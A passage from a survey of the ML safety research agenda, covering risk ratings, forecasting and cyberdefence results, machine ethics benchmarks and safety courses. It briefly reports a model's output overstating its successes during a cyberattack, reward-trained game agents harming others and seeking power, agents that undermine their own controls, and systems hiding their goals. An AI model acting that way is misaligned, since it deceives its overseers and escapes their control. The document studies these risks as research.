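so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Critch's example of a system that avoids disaster 99.99994% of the time has about 6.2 nines, which gives a 55% chance of getting through a million tasks safely. One more nine would raise that chance to 94%. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that even small improvements in a very reliable system can be worth a lot when a single failure would be permanent.

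### The existential motive

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* is explicitly about existential risk, but the 2021 agenda had discussed the subject much less openly. Hendrycks explained in his 2022 post that he and his colleagues had written the agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The motive was still visible in the appendix, where they rated each problem's importance by how much progress on it would reduce the risk of catastrophes, especially permanent ones. Fairness research could score zero on that scale even if it helped millions of people. This criterion explains the choice of problems better than lack of space does. Researchers who took up anomaly detection after reading the main text did not necessarily share the concern about catastrophes that had led to its inclusion.

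Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative routes to disaster, including AI weapons, deceptive systems, power-seeking systems, and a gradual loss of human skills as people hand more work to machines. They acknowledge that many people think existential risk from AI is improbable, with some estimates for the next century in single-digit percentages. They argue for starting early partly on the basis of experience with other technologies. The designers of early internet protocols did not build in security, and adding it later has been expensive. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

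### When safety research makes models more capable

Hendrycks and Mazeika worried that safety research could hasten the dangers by making models more capable in general. They called this a "capabilities externality". Their examples included training language models on people's preferences, the method that grew out of the 2016 problem of scalable oversight. People prefer answers from smarter models, so training on their preferences tends to make models smarter.

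"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" recommends that researchers measure a method's effects on both safety and general capabilities. For example, someone with a new method for detecting anomalies should report how well it detects them and whether it also raises the model's accuracy on ordinary images. More accurate models tend to be better at detecting anomalies anyway, so a method that improves detection without changing accuracy is clearer evidence of progress on safety.

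How closely calibration tracks accuracy can depend on how calibration is measured. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared two common measures across chat models. Root mean squared calibration error, which measures only the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and what happened, had a 95.5% correlation. A company that trained a more knowledgeable model could therefore report a better Brier score as a safety improvement, even if the model was as overconfident as before.

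One objection is that some long-term problems can only be studied in more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field will build such systems anyway. Another objection is that a company with good intentions should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think the money spent on racing might do more good in safety research. They partly accept a third objection, that safety work may create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner.

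A harder problem for their advice is that companies prefer methods that improve their products. At the time, training image classifiers to resist attacks made them much less accurate on ordinary images, which gave companies a reason not to do it. Hendrycks and Mazeika were aware of this, and wrote a questionnaire for researchers that asks whether a method improves general abilities. It also asks whether the method makes a model less useful, since competition would then discourage companies from using it. The ideal method does neither, which excludes a lot of research.

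### The ratings

Hendrycks and Mazeika rated twelve problems from one to three dots on each of three scales. Importance is how much risk good progress would remove, neglectedness is how little research others are doing, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. The table shows the number of dots.

| Heading | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
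| Robustness | Resisting attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Calibrated, understandable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Backdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Avoiding excess power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral philosophy by AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
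| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | ML for forecasting and decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperation between AI systems | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve problems have the top mark for importance, so a ranking by total dots depends mostly on the other two columns. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't add up the dots, but if they are added, cyberdefence ties for first with honesty, avoiding excess power and moral decision-making. Calibrated uncertainty and transparency tie for last. Critch had given interpretability, much the same subject as transparency, one of his two highest scores for helpfulness.

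The two rankings differ more over whether transparency research can succeed than over the value of understanding models. Hendrycks wrote in the post that the research had received tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defence research agency, without solid results. It also lacked agreed measures of progress. He listed the objection that people may be asking too much of neural networks, since they can't fully explain their own thinking either. A supporter could reply that a difficult problem deserves more effort if nothing else can replace transparency.

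Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the ratings as rough estimates that will probably change as research continues. Honesty moved from monitoring in 2021 to alignment in 2022. It fits both categories because researchers can either detect a dishonest model or train an honest one. Fairness is not among the twelve problems. It might have fitted under moral decision-making, but the goods Hendrycks and Mazeika want a model to represent there are pleasure, autonomy, the exercise of reason, knowledge, friendship and love, though the post does mention impartiality.

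### Cyberattacks and forecasts by 2026

The prediction about cyberattacks came true within a few years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. The model's output also overstated its successes and included passwords that did not work.

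ML for defence also made progress. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which programs searched widely used software for flaws and repaired them without human help. The finalists' programs found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results support the top mark for tractability. Hendrycks had also been right that the work needed no fundamental breakthrough of its own, since the finalists could build on commercial language models.

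The advice to work only on clearly defensive techniques has held up less well. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to build threat detectors and avoid programs that break into systems automatically. But a program that repairs unknown flaws first has to find them, and the best proof that a flaw is real is an input that triggers it, which an attacker also needs. The defender's main advantage is that they can run the program first and install the patch.

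Hendrycks and colleagues mostly pictured human attackers who use ML or take control of it. By autumn 2026, US agencies were also preparing for agents that undermine their own controls. The law now also reflects the argument that some models need protection from theft, since the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure them.

Forecasting has also improved faster than the ratings suggested. In 2022 Hendrycks considered it fairly far beyond the abilities of existing models. The best evidence since then comes from ForecastBench, which asks new questions about future events, so models can't have seen the answers in training. It compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, using Brier scores, where lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

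According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best score by a language model improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. Superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead, and the institute expected models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Models seem to have caught up a little earlier than expected, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the evidence fits equal accuracy better than superiority.

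Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024, while the models keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The institute itself planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

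Professional forecasters led bots in all four direct quarterly contests listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, which ran from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, although one lead was small enough to be due to chance. The gap was larger in the last contest (20.0 points) than in the first (11.3). The contests took place before the newest models existed, so they don't contradict the later result on ForecastBench.

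According to the same analysis, studies that test models on past events are hard to trust because information about the outcome often leaks into the test. Even if researchers give a model only documents written before a crisis, its training data may describe the crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed this kind of test in 2021.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The systems receive this price with the question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined whether they improve on it. Of the 527 forecasters on the list on 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price. None had reliably done better after a correction for the number of tests, without which about 26 of 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The superforecasters' median forecast did not clearly beat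 the price either, so a system could match the best human forecasters on these questions by copying the market.

Much of the improvement has come from general-purpose models, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika feared when they called this line of research tentative. A Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better calibrated. The 2021 proposal was about leaders in a crisis, who need to know which questions to ask and whether to trust the answers. ForecastBench supplies the questions and doesn't measure whether the forecasts improve anyone's decisions.

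## Machine ethics benchmarks, 2020 to 2026

Machine ethics entered the 2021 agenda mainly as something to test. ML researchers usually try to raise their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, so they find it hard to take up a subject without one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* that everyone wants AI to behave morally but nobody had a way to measure how well a system understands human values. Their seven-person team included Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, and Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on both the 2016 and 2021 agendas.

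They doubted that rules alone would be enough, because rules have exceptions and need interpretation. For example, the law might permit a machine to kill a five-year-old girl who is scouting for the Taliban, but that doesn't make it right. They wanted models to learn moral judgement from examples instead.

The 2021 agenda gave a reason to test models' conduct as well as their moral judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that sociopaths may know what is moral without being inclined to do it, and that good computer vision had not automatically produced good robots. A model could pass a written test on morality and still behave badly as an agent.

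### The ETHICS dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the ETHICS benchmark in 2020 and argued that ML researchers had already been working on small parts of moral philosophy. They treated fairness as part of justice and likened safety constraints to deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. They likened chatbots that imitate empathy to virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and systems that learn preferences to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing. Their scheme connected fairness and safety through moral theory, whereas DeepMind had grouped them by the kind of engineering work involved.

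The dataset has one part for each of the four theories and a fifth for commonsense morality, the moral standards most people accept by intuition.

| Part | What the model decides | Example | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Rejecting a job applicant for having red hair is unreasonable | 27,000 |
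| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a good excuse for not walking it now | 25,000 |
| Virtue | Whether a character shows a given trait | A customer who returns excess change is honest | 38,000 |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two events is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple beats eating a laundry pod | 23,000 |
| Commonsense | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong | Breaking into a building is wrong | 22,000 |

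(The red hair case is the team's illustration of impartiality, and the other rows follow the dataset's own examples.)

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, often in closely matched sets. In one scenario a woman knowingly leaves a shop with too much change, and in another she returns it. The two differ by only a few words, so a model can't get both right from the shop setting alone.

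Other workers then labelled the examples again. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense scenarios, the team kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed. Virtue examples needed agreement from all three workers, while pleasantness rankings needed a majority of seven. About half of the commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

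They also built a harder test set. They trained two small language models on four-fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest, and did this five times with different splits. The examples with the largest errors went into the hard set. This left out many questions that a model could answer from superficial cues.

For utilitarianism, the model gives each scenario a number, U, for how pleasant it is. If people ranked s₁ above s₂, the training loss is

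loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If the model scores the sour apple 1 and the laundry pod −1, the difference is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes them towards the right order. Nobody has to decide how many units of pleasure an apple is worth, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison in 2017 to learn from people's choices between video clips.

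The next table gives scores in per cent on the ordinary test, followed by the hard one.

| Part | Random guessing | GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | RoBERTa-large, trained on ETHICS | ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
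| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |

The scores in the first three rows are lower than the share of individual questions the models got right, because a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. Random guessing would get all four yes-or-no questions in a group right (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6.3% of the time. If errors on the four questions were independent, ALBERT's 59.9% for justice would mean it got about 88% of individual questions right.

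Some of the models' errors on ETHICS were strange. RoBERTa-large rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident involving the narrator. A smaller model gave a 97% probability that turning human bodies into atoms for paperclips was wrong. When the narrator did much the same thing because someone had asked for as many paperclips as possible, the probability fell to 59%. In a scenario about advising a woman to have her ovaries sterilised, changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability of "wrong" from 55% to 46%, reversing the verdict. These were small models, and scores rose with model size. Ren and colleagues later found that ETHICS scores closely track general ability.

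Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the filters select for agreement, so the dataset contains few of the cases on which people need advice. It also deliberately avoids subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A further set of about 1,000 posts, on which voters were roughly evenly split, tested whether models were less certain about them than about clear cases. The best model distinguished the two with an AUC of 69%, where 50% is chance.

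The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. When English-speaking workers in India relabelled the short commonsense scenarios, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The team suspected that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches. But the team had chosen uncontroversial topics, so the figure is weak evidence of how far people in India agree with people in the other three countries on morality in general.

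### Conduct in text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested conduct in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "open door". Together the games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects.

Students learned the programming language of the games and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked every passage where a player could do something morally significant. Each annotation records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it.

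The games sometimes reward immoral actions and fail to reward good ones. In one scene the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and in another earns nothing for helping an old man. In efficient routes written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent trained only on the score will therefore learn some immoral behavior.

The researchers started with an existing agent, CALM. A language model suggests commands, and a second network estimates Q(c, a), the future reward from taking action a in context c. They added an "artificial conscience", a RoBERTa model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which gives each action an immorality score f(a). The agent then chooses by

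Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

The last term is 1 if the score is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and the researchers set γ to 10. Suppose the agent expects 4 points from stealing a lamp and 3 from asking for it. If the conscience scores the theft above τ, the value of stealing falls to −6, and the agent asks for the lamp instead.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of game completed |
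|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the students' annotations as conscience | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's route | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives a figure of 64%, but its tables don't support it. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, though just over half of the total reduction came from two, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. The agent with a conscience also did less harm throughout training, so it did not have to learn to avoid harmful acts by committing them. This is a form of the safe exploration that Amodei and colleagues called for in 2016.

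The small loss of reward offers limited reassurance, because none of the agents completed even 4% of the games. The experts' routes contained few unnecessary immoral acts and still caused 14.12 points of harm, so finishing these games seems to require some wrongdoing. A more capable agent would therefore face a conflict between reward and morality that these agents never reached.

The main limit on the method was the quality of the moral judgement. The conscience had scored only 63.4% on the hard commonsense questions, while the students' annotations removed 96% of the harm. A conscience trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS allowed more harm overall (2.44 points) but fewer of the most serious acts. This suggests the five parts of ETHICS measure different things, at least when used to guide an agent.

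In 2023 Alexander Pan, Hendrycks and others released a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, based on 134 interactive stories. An agent picks from a list of choices and earns reward by reaching goals set within the stories. The stories contain more than half a million scenes, too many for students to annotate. The researchers had GPT-4 label them after finding that its labels were better than typical crowd workers' labels. The labels cover ethical violations such as deception and physical harm, damage to other characters' wellbeing, and gains in power.

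An agent trained only for reward did more harm and sought more power than one that chose at random. The researchers tried to correct this with a penalty like the one in Jiminy Cricket, and they added moral instructions to language models' prompts. These methods made the agents less harmful but tended to lower their reward, a trade-off that had barely appeared in the 25 older games. GPT-4 produced the labels and also played the games, so any kinds of harm it failed to recognize could affect both how it played and how it was scored.

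### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online for the public in October 2021. Visitors could type in any action and receive a verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong". Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from five existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS. Crowd workers accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training.

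Visitors soon found that Delphi rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. A model can make such errors and still have a high average score. If one question in 50 concerned a particular group, getting all of those questions wrong would lower a model's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critique of Delphi within weeks. They objected mainly that its makers had collected some people's opinions, averaged them, and presented the result as moral truth. If 60% of annotators think an act is acceptable and 40% think it is wrong, a model that answers "it's okay" hides the disagreement and gives the minority no weight. The annotators were also not representative of humanity. Talat and colleagues argued that people reach moral judgements by giving reasons and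 answering for them, which a model trained to predict labels does not do.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was descriptive, meaning that it predicted how people like its annotators would judge a situation, and that nobody should use it for advice. They added warnings to the website and worked to reduce Delphi's racist and sexist answers. They also argued that leaving morality out of AI would not be neutral, because AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences.

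The last argument is strong, but the claim that Delphi was descriptive didn't match what visitors saw. Delphi labeled an act okay, where a descriptive system could have shown that 60% of annotators found it acceptable. This criticism applies less to ETHICS because its designers removed most examples on which people disagreed, but that also means the benchmark provides little information about difficult cases.

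### From verdicts to reasons

A model's moral verdicts may be unstable even when treated only as descriptions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about what models prefer, and how closely those preferences match people's, could not be upheld.

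In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and argued against treating agreement with human verdicts as the main measure. Reasonable people disagree about verdicts, and a model can reach the right one for a bad reason.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by some of the same researchers, shows why the reasons matter. It compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, scoring how well each identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and noticed missing information. On the short stories common in earlier tests, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly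 worse than people. The earlier stories had made the task easier because they contained few irrelevant details.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of moral reasoning, with 1,000 dilemmas. It appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. In 59% of the dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act by itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules on reporting.

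The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write 23,018 marking criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning should include or avoid, and carries a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every set. An AI model then marked each tested model's thinking trace, which is the reasoning it produced before its final answer.

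This design allows for disagreement about the answer. In a check on 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two groups' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criteria therefore didn't noticeably favour one side, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias.

The next table shows the percentage of criteria that some of the 14 models satisfied.

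| Model | Identifying what matters | Clear reasoning | Weighing considerations logically | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
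| Average of all 14 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing one consideration against another. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to developers' emphasis on preventing harm. The scoring method may also explain part of the gap, since a model can meet a criterion about what to avoid by not mentioning it. In the traces Chiu and colleagues inspected, Claude models often recommended a nuanced compromise without giving concrete steps, which lowered their helpfulness scores.

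The scores hardly correlated with results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning or user preference (r between −0.25 and 0.22). This sets *MoReBench* apart from ETHICS and would be useful, because a company could not raise its score simply by training a more capable model. But the comparison is uneven, because open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 show their actual traces, while companies with closed models tend to release only summaries. A summary may leave out a consideration that was in the full trace, so Gemini's low scores could partly reflect what Google chose to show. Longer traces also have more chances to satisfy a criterion. After the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared, having come first in none before.

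The marking also adds noise. The AI marker, GPT-oss-120b, scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human experts, and it was also one of the 14 models being tested. GPT-5 scored 77 as a marker but cost about 80 times as much.

Another 150 examples test whether models can reason within a given moral theory. Models did best with Kant's deontology (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people.

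### Google DeepMind's proposals

More fundamentally, a written chain of reasons may not show moral understanding at all. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They named three obstacles to testing for competence.

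The first is the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Training data includes most published dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer may be memorized. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, describes the proposed remedy as new questions that are unlike anything in the training data and prompt a model to guess what the user wants to hear. One question involves an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination.

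Another obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many features at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could therefore vary one detail at a time. For example, a model might have to choose which of two patients gets the only hospital bed. Its answer should change if the other patient becomes the sicker one, but not if a patient's coat is a different colour. A model that reacts to the coat or ignores the illness fails, even if its original answer was right. The tester would also repeat each question in different formats to address the instability that Oh and Demberg found.

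The third obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures, a problem that better test questions cannot remove. The article suggests an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. This responds to Talat and colleagues' objection, but somebody would still have to decide who speaks for a culture whose members disagree.

The article proposes tests and doesn't rank models. Joshua May, a co-author interviewed by UAB Reporter, doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He objects to claims of "moral expertise" that rest on people preferring a model's advice to a newspaper columnist's. The difference between moral competence and good answers would matter most if a hospital used a model to allocate organs, because a model that gives good answers for bad reasons might fail on an unfamiliar case.

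*MORU, a benchmark for generalized moral compassion*, tested ten models on moral reasoning under uncertainty. GPT-5.2 came first with 84.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last with 67.6%. All ten were weak on intellectual humility and on caution towards unfamiliar kinds of beings. MINT Research Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so produce different conclusions about models. Until researchers agree on a definition, a ranking can only show which model best fits one team's idea of good moral reasoning.

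### Ethics as the study of who is harmed

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study how deployed systems affect people, rather than what moral views the systems can express. They ask whom a system harms, who profits from it, and whether the people affected can object.

The hospital algorithm that used health costs as a proxy for health needs ranked patients without expressing moral judgments or giving reasons, so nobody could have tested it with ETHICS or *MoReBench*. A language model that answered every justice question correctly could still show the same bias against Black patients if a hospital gave it the same cost records and asked it which patients to help.

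Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented the justice part of ETHICS as an improvement on existing fairness research. They rightly pointed out that mathematical definitions of fairness can conflict and may suit only one task, and they based their own examples on people's judgements about everyday life. But their test covers whether a stated reason for unequal treatment is acceptable, and discrimination often comes without one. The dataset also doesn't identify subgroups by age, sex or similar characteristics, so researchers can't use it to compare how a model treats them.

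*MoReBench* is even further from this work. It removed scenarios that contained discrimination or bias, treating them as harmful content. This may have spared the people who wrote the criteria from reading upsetting material, but it also removed many of the situations that concern AI ethics researchers most.

Some questions in AI ethics cannot be answered by examining a model's output. For example, no test of Netflix's recommendation software could have revealed the company's decision to release its subscribers' viewing records.

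Machine ethics benchmarks can't replace research on who is harmed. *DecodingTrust* and *TrustLLM* sensibly list machine ethics and fairness under separate headings. The two subjects overlap when a model makes decisions about people. For example, a hospital could test an agent's moral sensitivity by giving it patients' cost records, asking it to choose 30 patients for extra care, and checking whether it points out that costs may understate the needs of people with poor access to doctors. The hospital would then have to compare the agent's choices with each group's needs, because an agent that mentions the problem may still choose the wrong patients.

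## Courses, textbooks and grants, 2022 to 2026

The people behind the 2021 agenda actively promoted it to other researchers. In August 2022 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released Introduction to ML Safety, a free online course that he had spent eight months preparing.

The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* gives several reasons for creating the course. Richard Ngo's earlier course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, had given hundreds of people a conceptual overview, but no course introduced students to experimental safety research in ML. Existing courses also lacked the usual university format of lectures, readings and assignments, which would make a course easier for universities to adopt. Most existing material assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, and the Center thought it could not assume this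 of the ML researchers it wanted to recruit.

### Eight weeks of ML safety

The spring 2023 course ran for eight weeks at five hours a week, and the Center for AI Safety paid students $500 for completing it. Applicants needed to know deep learning, calculus, and either linear algebra or statistics. The course began with an introduction to risk analysis, then followed the agenda's four headings, and ended with existential risk.

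| Module | Lectures | Coding assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction, review of deep learning | Review exercise |
| Hazard analysis | Risk formula, accident models, extreme events without precedent | None |
| Robustness | Attacks, extreme events | Methods for resisting attacks |
| Monitoring | Anomalies, uncertainty, transparency, backdoors, emergent behaviour | Detecting anomalies; detecting backdoors |
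| Alignment | Honesty, avoiding excess power, machine ethics | Finding inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
| Systemic safety | Decision-making, cyberdefence, cooperation between AI systems | None |
| Existential risk | Arguments, routes to disaster, safety versus capabilities | None |

The coding work is mostly on topics for which ML already had datasets and measures. No lecture is about fairness or privacy, though the one on machine ethics comes closest. In a final assignment, students assess the arguments for AI safety for themselves.

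The Center for AI Safety has used two names for the alignment module. It is "Alignment" in the announcement and the 2023 course description, but "Control" in the introductory file in the course's code repository, *Introduction to ML Safety*, which gives no reason for the different name. The definitions are nearly the same (reducing the hazards inherent in a model or an ML system). Hendrycks used "alignment" again in his 2024 textbook. According to the opening of the same introductory file, the course covers ways to reduce existential risks, a motive that appeared mainly in the appendix of the 2021 agenda.

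The launch announcement came too early to include enrolment figures. In March 2026 the course website still invited people to register interest in the next semester, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*, but this does not show that another class took place.

### An engineer's review

About a month after the launch, an engineer who had worked on safety in the oil and gas industry reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer liked its use of established safety engineering but found the four headings "rather fuzzy", asking why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to use isn't also aligned.

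The pneumonia model could have ranked asthmatics as low-risk just as reliably in every hospital, which suggests an answer to the reviewer. But the reviewer had noticed a real problem, because Hendrycks himself has moved topics between headings. He put systems that exploit a poor proxy under alignment in 2021, under monitoring in the course and under robustness in the textbook. He also moved backdoors from monitoring to robustness, and honesty from monitoring to alignment. The headings help a teacher cover the field, but they don't divide it into separate problems.

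The reviewer also disliked the course's risk formula and preferred the simpler

Risk = probability × severity.

If all the hospital agent's unsafe discharges are equally severe, both formulas give the same total, but the course's version has a separate factor for each check, so an engineer can see which check to improve.

Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, added replies to the review. The reviewer doubted that better cyberdefence would help align AI with human values, and Woodside answered that someone could steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly. The reviewer also doubted that rotating pictures to train image classifiers would help align a far more powerful system. Woodside agreed, but said that such work could help researchers understand what general robustness requires.

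The reviewer's other main complaint was that the module on existential risk relied on broad arguments and the opinions of famous people rather than on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a danger could lead to harm. Woodside replied that the module was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the autumn. A commenter defended the light treatment because some students wanted only the technical content and might leave if they thought they had to accept the case for existential risk first. The reviewer answered that it would then be better to remove the module. The complaint about famous people's opinions is fair, since the course is for people who are not yet persuaded and so have the least reason to accept such opinions in place of an argument.

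### The 2024 textbook

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is for readers with no background in AI or philosophy. The table uses the publisher's page counts and gives shares of the 488 pages in the book's eight chapters.

| Chapter | Main content | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic AI risks | Malicious use, races between developers or armies, failures of organisations, AI systems beyond control | 48 | 10% |
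| 2. AI fundamentals | How models learn, and how they improve with size | 64 | 13% |
| 3. Single-agent safety | The four headings of 2021 | 61 | 13% |
| 4. Safety engineering | Risk formulas, safe design, accident models, extreme events | 62 | 13% |
| 5. Complex systems | Why AI systems and societies are hard to predict and steer | 41 | 8% |
| 6. Beneficial AI and machine ethics | Law, fairness, markets, wellbeing, social welfare, moral uncertainty | 79 | 16% |
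| 7. Collective action problems | Game theory, cooperation, conflict, evolution | 84 | 17% |
| 8. Governance | Company structure, national rules, treaties, control of computing power | 49 | 10% |

Fairness takes up about 11 pages of chapter 6, or 2% of the total. Catastrophic risk gets more space than the first row shows, because it also motivates much of the other material. In chapter 3, for example, the parts on monitoring, robustness and alignment each discuss "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome such as a system that hides its goals until it can act on them.

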